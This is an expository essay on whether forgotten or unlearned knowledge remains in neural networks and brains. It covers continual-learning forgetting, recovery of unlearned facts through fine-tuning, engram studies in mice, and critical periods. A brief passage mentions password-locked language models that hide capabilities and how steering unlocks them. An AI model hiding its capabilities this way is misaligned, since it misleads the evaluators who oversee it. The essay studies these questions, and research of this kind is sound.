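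The last row of the table shows why a successful probe does not prove memory. After ten tasks, the probe scored more than twice what the network had achieved just after learning the first task. The excess must come from the probe's own training or from features the network learned in later tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) acknowledges a similar warning from Gido van de Ven and colleagues, and adds a test that resets the classifier to measure how much performance can be recovered.

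Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that small losses can look unimportant only because researchers compare them with the wrong total. Suppose a probe scores 60 per cent before a network learns a task, 80 per cent just afterwards and 65 per cent after later tasks. The score has fallen by only 15 points out of 80, but learning the task added only 20 points, so three-quarters of the gain is gone. Hess and colleagues found that, when measured as a share of the gain, forgetting in the internal representations tends to be as catastrophic as forgetting in the outputs. Davari and colleagues' results therefore show that useful information remains, but not how much of it came from the first task.

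### Spurious forgetting in language models

Facts about invented people avoid some of this difficulty, because a network cannot infer them from general features. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on descriptions of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

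To find out whether the facts were still there, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model from various points in training on the questions about half of the original people, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96 per cent for those from the end of training. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the fine-tuning could not have taught the model these answers. This is good evidence that the facts were stored, but not that they were easy to reach, because the fine-tuning used a great deal of data.

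Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the new training mainly disrupted the model's "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They traced much of the disruption to the lower layers. Keeping those layers fixed during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. This did not prevent all of the disruption, since more than half of the answers were still wrong, but none of the other methods they tried without old data exceeded 22 per cent.

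### Recovery before the old text returns

Performance sometimes recovers without any retraining on the old material. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 100 news articles, one at a time. They gave it ten training steps on each article and went through the whole set five times in the same order. After each article, they measured the model's loss on all the others.

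As expected, the loss on the first article rose while the model trained on later ones. But in the second round it peaked at around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had undone more than half of the forgetting. Yang and colleagues measure this with a recovery score:

recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before the article returns) ÷ (peak loss − loss just after the previous training on it)

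If the loss on an article is 1.0 just after the model trains on it, peaks at 2.0, and falls to 1.4 before the model trains on it again, the score is 0.6, where 1 is a full recovery.

The researchers call this anticipatory recovery. It did not occur when they shuffled the articles in each round, and it was stronger in larger models. Some image models showed it too. The model never saw two articles together in one input, so it could not have read which article came next. The researchers suspect that neighbouring articles develop similar internal representations, so that training on one helps with the others near it. Their early experiments support this, since training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after.

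The articles had no systematic overlap in content, so much of what the model recovered must have remained in its weights. But the model had already been through the whole sequence at least once, so this experiment does not show that a skill would return if its data were never repeated.

### Recovery when the old data never return

Two years later, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that recovery was possible without repeating any of the old material. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies until it had learned all the facts about two groups of people. For each attribute, such as home town, they had split the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

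Recall of the first group's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly, without the initial collapse.

The collapse happened because fine-tuning shifted all of the model's internal states in the same direction, which favoured the new people's half of the answers. Suppose that for one old fact the model scores the correct answer, Leeds, at 5, York, from the same half, at 3, and Boston, from the other half, at 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the score of every answer in Boston's half, Boston rises to 6 and the model answers "Boston". The model still scores Leeds above York, and subtracting 4 from the shifted scores would restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across the old facts, the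 collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales the internal state to a fixed size. If the part of the state specific to a fact has length 3, and a shared shift at right angles to it has length 4, the total length is 5. Rescaling the total to 1 leaves the specific part with length 0.6, instead of the 1 it would have without the shift. At first, shrinking the specific parts helps with the new facts, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right answers, the shift weakens them, so further training shrinks the shift, which also restores the old facts. In a simplified model without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

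The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of facts it already knew collapsed and then recovered when they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but did not recover when they fine-tuned it on the makers of real products. They suggest this is because the type of product hints at its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and training does not undo it. In both cases, removing the single strongest component of the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Most of the facts that seemed lost after training on products were therefore still stored, even though further training alone did not bring them back.

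This explanation is based on one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways. Palit and colleagues cite work by Suhas Kotha and others in which changing the prompt alone restored capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, those models had possessed the capabilities all along.

### When old knowledge really is lost

The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments is a more lasting kind of forgetting. Besides the shared shift, each old fact's internal state drifts in its own direction, towards the answers of the new facts most similar to it. These small changes accumulate, and no single correction reverses them all.

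Networks can also run out of storage capacity. At the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that Marek and colleagues cite, a model with 6 million parameters can store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish text. One had previously been trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. To preserve the models' existing abilities, they penalised changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. The model with less prior training improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could not.

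Marek and colleagues did not test whether the lost English could be recovered. But when they made the penalty strong enough to prevent most of the forgetting, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target for Spanish, as one would expect if the weights could not hold both languages. The two-weight unit, by contrast, lost its old task even though a solution to both tasks was available. In models with spare capacity, mixing in text generated by the old model nearly eliminated forgetting, so a lack of capacity does not explain most of the losses in this section.

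### Testing whether unlearning removes facts

Developers sometimes try to train a model to forget particular information, such as private or copyrighted text from its training data. This is called machine unlearning. A model that stops giving the unwanted answers may have lost the information or may only have stopped expressing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as completely removed when the weights no longer depend on it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after complete removal would be the same, apart from random variation in training, so no method could recover the date from them.

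Since nobody can try every method, they propose a practical test:

1. Choose facts that do not imply one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The test is similar in design to Hinton and Plaut's experiment. If accuracy on the remaining facts returns, the information must have been in the weights, because the fine-tuning did not supply it. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as

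recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. One set was major twentieth-century events and their years. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent in every case where unlearning had done little harm to the model's other knowledge. Like the mirage score, this rate counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent on four-choice questions, correcting for chance would lower an 88 per cent recovery rate to about 81 per cent, which is still high.

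Failing to recover the facts would be weaker evidence than recovering them because, as Deeb and Roger point out, if each fact were hidden in a different place in the network, uncovering some would not uncover the rest. They tried to create a difficult case by teaching a model random birthdays in its lower layers, then training only the upper layers to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent, so the test worked here too.

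The test works better for isolated facts than for skills. Programming, for example, can't be split into independent parts, so practice on some problems could teach a model to solve others. If the skill came back after such practice, it would be hard to tell whether the model had recovered it or learned it again.

### Why unrelated data can restore knowledge

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned facts even when the new data seem unrelated to them. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who created the unlearning benchmark BLUR, compared fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to the removed topic. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, for instance, they used texts about Harry Potter, texts about wizards in general, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. More relevant texts appeared to restore more.

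*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ranking came partly from the set-up. The texts differed in length, so some models received more training steps than others, and recovery sometimes peaked midway through training. When the researchers gave every text the same number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the relevant texts' advantage disappeared. For the Harry Potter model, even the filler worked about as well as the other texts.

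They propose that similarity of sentence form matters more than topic. To measure it, they count the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75.

In the main experiment, a model that knew about 200 fictitious authors unlearned ten of them. It was then fine-tuned and tested on whether it could again give those authors' full names when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, with an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions. A second set contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, with a similarity of 0.45. The second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of unlearning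 with one method, a few updates on the second set restored names that the first set did not restore at all.

Unlike the first set of questions, the second contained none of the names that the model was supposed to recover, so the names must have come from the weights. Yoon and colleagues found that training on questions of the same form changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten questions. The unlearning seems to have suppressed a way of answering as well as the particular answers, which resembles the disrupted task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe.

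### Watching a clause return in a small network

In large language models, researchers have to infer what unlearning did to the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks in which they could read the stored knowledge directly. Each network learned a logical formula such as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈)

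The network has to determine whether at least one of the clauses in brackets is true. Some units detect particular clauses and have clearly positive weights for the variables in those clauses. Other units suppress false alarms.

The researchers erased one clause from each network in one of three ways. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only data without the clause. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks and counted how many passes through the data each needed to detect the erased clause at least 80 per cent of the time.

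| Erasing method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | On all clauses | On other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 17 passes | not within 60 passes | not within 60 passes |

The figures are medians. When the clause was erased with gradient ascent or task vectors, it often came back after fine-tuning on data that did not include it. After either method, the pattern of weights for the erased clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, which helps explain why it came back. The damaged AND unit's connection weights also kept almost the same direction.

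Kodama and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning made the clause work again by changing the weights at random or by systematically reversing the erasing step. They split the change in the weights during recovery into a part along the line of the erasing step and a part at right angles to it. For networks erased with task vectors, the part along that line made up between 91 and 100 per cent of the change on average, and the results for gradient ascent were similar. Random changes would not stay so close to one line, so this is strong evidence for reversal.

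It is less clear why data about other clauses reverses the step. Kodama and colleagues suggest that clauses partly share features, so repairing one helps repair another. But recovery also occurred when the clauses shared no variables, and the researchers leave when and why it happens to future work. It is also unknown whether the same account applies to large language models, where the stored facts are much harder to read.

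### Methods that remove more, and what to compare them with

Distillation erased the clause much more thoroughly in these experiments. The second network's weights for the erased clause were almost unrelated to the original ones, and training on other clauses never restored it. This is expected, because the second network had never trained on examples of that clause. When it later learned the clause in 17 passes, it was probably learning it for the first time.

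That figure is also a baseline for measuring savings in the other networks. After gradient ascent, the network needed 7 passes instead of 17, a saving of about 59 per cent. After the task-vector method, the saving was about 41 per cent. These savings are rough because the distilled network's weights were organised around the other clauses, which may have made a new one harder to learn. This could also explain why the distilled network failed to learn the clause from data that included all the clauses.

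Two of Deeb and Roger's three unlearning methods also appeared to remove more when the facts were random birthdays learned through fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, little recoverable information can have remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than original training does. Success at removing recently added facts may therefore be poor evidence that a method can remove older ones.

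Yoon and colleagues rewrote the unwanted questions in many different forms before training the model to unlearn them. Fine-tuning on questions of one form then restored much less of what had been unlearned. This shows resistance to one kind of recovery, but another kind might still succeed.

The best comparison would be with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. If the unlearned model recovers a fact no more easily than the retrained model learns it, there is no sign that anything remained. Hu and colleagues call this comparison the gold standard but say it is usually impractical for large language models. Retraining is expensive, the original data may be unavailable, and it can be hard to tell which documents the model learned a given fact from.

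Examining how the model has changed internally takes less computation, but does not settle whether the knowledge remains. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models and measured how sensitive each model's predictions were to its individual weights, before and after. Methods that produced similar amounts of forgetting in the outputs could have very different effects inside the model. On one model, two methods changed this sensitivity by 0.03 per cent for text on the unwanted topic. Another method changed it by 7 per cent for that text and by 6 per cent for related text that the model was supposed to keep. They caution that even a large change does not prove that the knowledge has gone. A small change may also be enough to remove something the model had learned only shallowly, so it is not proof that the knowledge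 remains.

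## How do brains keep abilities and memories when input is withheld?

A saved neural network keeps its weights unchanged, but a brain stays active in darkness and during sleep, and its connections keep changing whether or not relevant input arrives. This makes it harder to establish that an ability or memory is still present in a brain than in a saved network. Neuroscientists have found ways to test this, some of which closely resemble the methods researchers use on artificial networks.

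### Labelling the cells of a memory

When a mouse learns something, some of its neurons become active and switch on a gene called *Fos*. Researchers can engineer mice so that this gene also triggers production of a light-sensitive protein. In one common version, the drug doxycycline blocks the protein whenever it is in the mouse's food. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the mouse off the drug a day or so before it learns something.
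2. Let it learn. The neurons that become active make the protein, which labels them.
3. Put the mouse back on the drug, so that later experiences label no more cells.
4. Days or weeks later, shine light into the brain through an optical fibre. The labelled neurons fire, and the others do not respond to the light.

Neuroscientists call the cells that store a memory its engram. According to *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023), a cell usually has to meet at least two of four conditions to count as part of an engram. The conditions are that the cell was active during learning, that it changed physically as a result, that it becomes active again during recall, and that it is either needed for recall or able to trigger it. Labelling alone establishes only the first condition, and only roughly, because a mouse that is off the drug for a day has other experiences too.

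### Infant memories in adult mice

Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, gave 17-day-old mice foot shocks in a distinctive cage. A day later, the mice froze in that cage, a sign of fear. After eight days, they froze no more than mice that had never been shocked, whereas mice shocked as adults still froze.

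In a further experiment, the researchers labelled the cells that were active during the infant training. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers put them in a different cage and shone a light on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They switched the light on and off for three minutes at a time, and the mice froze more when it was on. The light did not make mice freeze if they had visited the first cage in infancy without any shocks, even though they had about as many labelled cells in that region. Something specific to the shocks had therefore survived for more than six weeks, although the cage itself had stopped triggering it within eight days of training.

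The result depended on the rate of stimulation. In a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, light flashing four times a second made the mice freeze, but the standard 20 flashes a second did not. Someone who had tried only the standard rate might have concluded that the memory was gone. Evaluators of language models can make the same mistake when they conclude from failed prompts that a capability is absent.

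Power and colleagues also report that they permanently reinstated a lost infant memory. They labelled cells while infant mice explored a cage without shocks. When the mice were adults, they switched those cells on with light while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the cage they had explored as infants, even without the light. The adult shocks taught the mice the fear, but because the shocks took place elsewhere, the link to the infant cage must have come from what the labelled cells had stored.

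### Ordinary forgetting and the loss of spines

Adult mice also forget. Mice prefer to explore new objects, so O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024), in *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, tested their memory by offering a familiar object and a new one. They measured the preference as

(time with new object − time with familiar object) ÷ total time with both

A mouse that spends 30 seconds with the new object and 20 with the familiar one scores 0.2, and a mouse that shows no preference scores zero. The mice clearly preferred the new object a day after training, but not two weeks after.

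The dentate gyrus had about the same number of labelled cells at both times, but fewer of them became active again during the later test. After two weeks, the labelled cells also had fewer and smaller dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on a neuron's branches that receive many of its connections from other neurons.

Three minutes of light just before the two-week test restored the mice's preference for the new object. The evidence is fairly weak. It comes from eight mice that received the light and eleven that didn't, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.002 to 0.34, so the true effect could be close to zero.

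A second test used no light. Some mice had a five-minute reminder with the original objects an hour before the test, and then recognised the objects. Mice that had never seen the objects before showed no memory an hour after the same five minutes, so the reminded mice must have retained something from their original training. This is savings in Ebbinghaus's sense, with the untrained mice as the baseline for first-time learning, though only five mice had the reminder.

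O'Leary and colleagues' experiments show that enough of the forgotten engram remained for light or a reminder to bring recognition back. The researchers conclude that the engram was still intact, which seems too strong because the cells had lost spines.

### Memories disrupted by lost sleep

Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, studied how mice remember one another. A mouse spends more time with a stranger than with a cagemate, but a day after meeting the stranger it normally divides its time equally between the two. Mice kept awake for six hours after the meeting still treated the other mouse as a stranger the next day.

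Shining light on the labelled cells five to ten minutes before the test restored recognition. The same light did not restore it in control mice, whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. Each group had 9 to 12 mice.

The drug roflumilast, which slows the breakdown of a signalling molecule in cells, also restored recognition when it was injected into the mice half an hour before the test, even five days after the meeting. The drug contains no information about which mouse the animal had met, so that information must already have been in the brain. The drug plays the same role as a meaningless password or the word "Okay" at the start of an answer.

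A treatment that made mice less curious about strangers would also make them divide their time equally, so this result could reflect a lack of interest rather than an effect on memory. But Sarma and colleagues report that light could also bring back individual social memories selectively, which a general loss of curiosity would not explain.

### Light and steering compared

Switching on labelled cells resembles how Le and colleagues unlocked password-locked language models by restoring one component of their activations. Both methods need a record from a time when the memory or skill was in use, and both can reveal stored information that ordinary inputs do not.

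However, ordinary inputs fail for different reasons. A password-locked model has the same weights whether or not the password is in the prompt. The mice met the same cage or objects both times, but their brains had changed, which can't happen to a network with frozen weights. The forgetful mice are therefore more like the networks that seemed to forget facts while training on new ones, because those networks also kept much of the information after their weights changed.

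Each mouse experiment tests one or two memories with a simple measure such as freezing. It can show that some trace of an event survived, but it reveals little about how much detail survived. By contrast, researchers can take thousands of facts that a network has forgotten, retrain it on half of them, and test it on the other half.

### Visual cortex in the dark

An animal's visual cortex stays active in darkness, even though its eyes supply almost no information. *Rapid and active stabilization of visual cortical firing rates* reports that neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rodents fire at similar average rates during long periods of light and darkness.

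Berkes, Orban and colleagues, in *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, examined the patterns in this activity. They recorded from 16 electrodes in each of 14 awake ferrets, aged 29 to 151 days, while the animals watched a film or sat in complete darkness. For every two-millisecond interval, they noted which of the 16 electrodes picked up activity, so there were 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible patterns.

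They compared how often each pattern occurred in the two conditions, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a pattern's frequency during the film and q is its frequency in darkness, the divergence is

sum over all patterns of p × log₂(p ÷ q)

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record the film patterns with a code designed for the dark ones. Suppose there were only two patterns, each occurring half the time during the film, but 75 and 25 per cent of the time in darkness. The divergence would be 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.21 bits. It is zero if the frequencies are the same in both conditions.

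In visually mature ferrets, the divergence was less than 1.5 per cent of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the patterns. The match improved with visual experience and depended on which electrodes were active together, not just on how active each one was. The published version, *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011), adds that the growing similarity was specific to activity evoked by natural scenes.

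### Expectations or the imprint of connections?

Berkes and colleagues interpret the activity in darkness as samples from the brain's prior expectations. On their view, the visual cortex works out what probably caused an image by using Bayes' rule:

P(cause | image) = P(image | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(image)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before the image arrives. If darkness is equally likely whatever the cause, it doesn't favour any cause, so the result equals the prior. The average result over many natural images should also equal the prior, if the brain's expectations match the world. For example, if 60 per cent of the edges in natural scenes are horizontal, an accurate visual system would assign horizontal edges an average probability of 60 per cent over many scenes, and should assign them 60 per cent in darkness too. The theory therefore predicts that activity in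 the dark will match the average activity during natural vision.

Some evidence for stored expectations comes from behaviour. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) describes an experiment in which people compared the orientations of unclear images. Their judgements were biased towards horizontal and vertical, and the size of the bias was consistent with how common those orientations are in photographs.

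A simpler explanation is that connections shape any activity that passes through them. If seeing has strengthened the connections between certain neurons, those neurons will tend to fire together in the dark, even if the activity began as noise. In *Where's the Noise?*, Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015) showed that even noise is unnecessary. They built a network of all-or-nothing units, much like the AND unit, with no random element. Its connections changed as it received sequences of letters. The researchers then stopped both the letters and the changes to the connections, and let each unit adjust only its own threshold. The network remained active, and its spontaneous patterns resembled those the letters had evoked.

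These explanations may be compatible. Hartmann and colleagues built their network from simple local rules, but they say its behaviour resembled sampling from expectations. The ferret recordings fit both explanations. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) warn that evidence of sampling may not show whether a system uses a model of how images arise, because systems without such a model can sample too.

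On either account, the patterns in the dark reflect something stored in the connections, but not all of them come from seeing. Kettlewell, Sederberg and Smith (2025), in *Stereotyped Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Spontaneous Activity in Visual Cortex*, recorded organised activity across the visual cortex of young ferrets before their eyes had opened. The evidence for visual learning is therefore the patterns' increasing match with natural scenes, rather than their existence.

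That match may not be universal either. In zebrafish, *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* found the opposite trend in the tectum, a part of the brain that processes vision. The fish saw moving or stationary spots rather than films of natural scenes, so the results may not conflict. The paper also notes that spontaneous activity in adult animals is related to what the animal is doing, which has nothing to do with expected images.

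The closest artificial comparison to a brain without input is a language model given only a start-of-text marker. It samples from its unconditioned distribution, which serves as the prior. An image classifier has no similar distribution to sample from, so it gives the same answer every time it is shown a black image. Neither kind of network produces any output when it is idle.

### Hallucinations in people who have lost their sight

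People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have impaired vision but no mental disorder, and see things that are not there, such as patterns, faces, animals or whole scenes. They usually know that these are not real. Altieri and Battaglini (2026), in *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, cite an estimate that the syndrome affects about 20 per cent of people with significant visual impairment.

In *How do the blind 'see'?* (2020), Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues scanned the brains of five people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, 11 blind people without hallucinations and 13 sighted people. Three of the five people with the syndrome could report their hallucinations as they happened, by speaking or pressing a button. The researchers turned these reports into films and showed them to the sighted group. They also asked everyone to imagine faces, houses, objects and patterns on cue.

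Hallucinations activated areas throughout the visual system, and many of these areas were also active when sighted people watched the films. The correlation between the two maps of activity was statistically reliable but modest, typically 0.2.

The timing differed more clearly. In the early visual areas, activity began to rise an average of 2.3 scans before a reported hallucination, where each scan is one image in the scanner's sequence. In sighted people watching the films, it began to rise 0.3 scans before the picture appeared. Activity showed no early rise when people with the syndrome imagined something on cue. Hahamy and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity builds up in the early areas until it activates the rest of the visual system.

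The evidence for this build-up is limited because it comes from three people, and a report always lags behind the experience it describes. When the researchers timed the sighted group's activity from their own button presses, the rise began about one scan earlier, and the difference between the groups fell just short of significance. One of the three also saw a continuous stream of images that changed about 124 times in an eight-minute scan, or roughly every four seconds, so it would be hard to separate the build-up to one image from the activity caused by the previous one.

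The study provides better evidence that the brain can retain visual abilities for a long time without normal input. The three people who reported hallucinations saw faces, even though they had lost their vision 15, 16 and 22 years earlier and two of them could not perceive light at all. Their brains had evidently kept much of what is needed to produce a visual experience, though this does not show that they could recognise a real face if a surgeon restored their sight.

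A common explanation of the syndrome is that visual cortex becomes more excitable to make up for its missing input, as the units did in Reichert and colleagues' Boltzmann machine. *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19 people with the syndrome and 18 people with similar eye disease but no hallucinations. In one test, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head and increased the strength until the person saw a flash. More excitable cortex should need a weaker pulse. The median strength needed was 73 per cent of the machine's maximum for people with the syndrome and 78 per cent for the others, but the difference was not significant.

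That test included results from only 29 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Increased excitability would not fully explain the syndrome anyway, because most people who lose their sight never develop it. Altieri and Battaglini conclude that losing visual input is necessary for these hallucinations but not sufficient. The Boltzmann machine, by contrast, began producing images once its units had adjusted far enough.

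### Closing one eye or both

Loss of input can also alter the connections between neurons, especially in young animals. In *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex*, Zhou, Lai and Gan (2017) closed one or both eyes of four-week-old mice for three days. They used a microscope to track individual dendritic spines in a part of the visual cortex that receives input from both eyes.

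| Condition | Spines lost in three days | New spines in three days |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes open | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Opposite eye closed | 19.1% | 8.7% |
| Both eyes closed | 10.4% | 6.9% |

Closing the eye on the other side of the head from the cortex under the microscope greatly increased the loss of spines, but closing both eyes had no significant effect. Closing one eye made little difference in a neighbouring region that receives input only from that eye. Zhou and colleagues conclude that spines disappear because the two eyes compete for influence over the same neurons, not simply because input is absent.

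Four days after the eye was reopened, the mice still had 13.0 per cent fewer spines than at the start, compared with 3.7 per cent fewer in mice whose eyes had stayed open. The surviving spines had shrunk while the eye was closed, but they returned to their original size within two days of its reopening.

The missing spines do not prove that the mice had lost an ability. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which neurons recovered their normal responses after both eyes were open again. Vision may therefore recover without the original number of connections, just as an artificial network can perform the same task with different sets of weights.

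The difference between closing one eye and closing both also has a parallel in artificial networks, which can lose old skills when they train on new data but not when they receive no data. In both mice and networks, other input causes the loss. The parallel is not exact, because closing both eyes did enlarge dendritic spines in the mice's brains.

### Critical periods in artificial networks

A critical period is a stage of early development when a lack of normal input can permanently impair a skill. A child whose cataract is removed too late, for example, may never gain normal vision in that eye. Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make the young brain more adaptable than the adult one.

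Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry. They trained networks to classify photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to clear photographs and trained for another 160 epochs.

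If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched one trained only on clear photographs. Its final error rate was up to three times as high, although both had seen the same number of clear photographs. In another experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect when it began late in training.

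The falling learning rate may be part of the explanation. The researchers reduced it by 3 per cent after every epoch, so by epoch 60 it was 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent, of its starting value, and a network given clear photographs late had less opportunity to change. The falling rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues found a similar, slower effect with a constant learning rate.

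The type of deficit also mattered:

- Turning the photographs upside down caused no lasting harm. The network recovered once they were the right way up.
- Replacing the photographs with random noise caused lasting harm, but much less than blurring them did.

The result with noise is more surprising because noise, unlike a blurred image, contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns from blurred images that the world has no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise. They compare this with animals raised in the dark, which have a longer critical period and milder effects than animals raised in the light with a visual deficit.

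To see what had changed inside the networks, they estimated each layer's Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the layer's weights would affect the network's predictions. In a normal network, the total across layers rose quickly at first and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving. The network was most sensitive to blur when the total was high. Training on blurred photographs made the network rely mainly on its top layers. The middle layers could partly recover their role if the blur ended early, but they stayed underdeveloped if it ended late.

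*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) later extended the result to networks with two sources of input, which are closer to an animal with two eyes. Researchers blurred one source at the start of training, then trained for another 180 epochs with both clear. The longer the blur had lasted, the worse the final network performed. Its units came to favour the source that had always been clear, even though each source contained information that the other lacked. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

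In these experiments, the network fails to develop a skill rather than losing one it had. After a long period of blur, it has never acquired the ability to use fine detail, so a better prompt could not bring that ability out, and further training of the same kind does not supply it. Someone who tested only the finished network could not tell this failure from forgetting.

### Rehearsal and decay

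The brain also rehearses memories when it receives no input. Guskjolen and Cembrowski describe how neurons in the hippocampus replay recent experiences during sleep and quiet rest, 20 or more times faster than they happened. In some experiments, disrupting this replay prevented the memory from lasting. A memory can therefore grow stronger overnight without new input.

Stored weights are not rehearsed, but they do not decay unless the file is damaged. A fact that a model recalls once in 50 attempts will be just as hard to elicit after the model has spent ten years on a disk. The mouse researchers needed light and drugs to find out whether time alone had removed anything, whereas an intact file is enough to show that it has not.

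Artificial networks can rehearse if someone arranges it. Marek and colleagues did this by mixing examples from earlier copies of a model into its training. This resembles replay, except that the researchers decided when it happened and what it included.

Some artificial networks also change while in use. Hartmann and colleagues' network adjusts its thresholds when its input stops, and systems such as TTT-E2E update some of their weights as they process text. A long period without the usual input may harm such networks, as it may harm brains. Reichert and colleagues' Boltzmann machine, for example, lost its ability to produce digits and shapes when it kept learning from empty input.

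## How does stored competence in a network differ from stored rules in a symbolic program?

Artificial networks and brains keep much of what they have learned in the connections between their units. A program built from explicit rules keeps its knowledge in written statements. Suppose such a program answers questions about animals from this list:

1. Dogs have fur: true.
2. Fish have fins: true.
3. Cats have gills: false.

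While the program is off, anyone can open the file, count three facts and delete the first. When the program next runs, it can no longer answer the question about dogs and fur, but its other two answers are unchanged.

A very small network can hold the same three facts in four weights. Each statement is coded as four numbers, and the network multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. A positive total means "true", a negative total means "false", and zero means the network has no answer. Suppose training has set the weights to 1, −1, 3 and 1.

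| Statement | Code | Total | Total with the third weight set to 0 | Total with 1 subtracted from every weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish have fins | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cats have gills | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |

Every weight contributes to every answer, so no single weight holds the fact about dogs. Setting the third weight to 0 weakens all three answers but removes none. Someone can still delete the fact about dogs by subtracting 1 from every weight, which leaves the other two totals unchanged. This works with the network switched off, but only for someone who knows the codes. The four weights alone do not even show how many facts the network holds.

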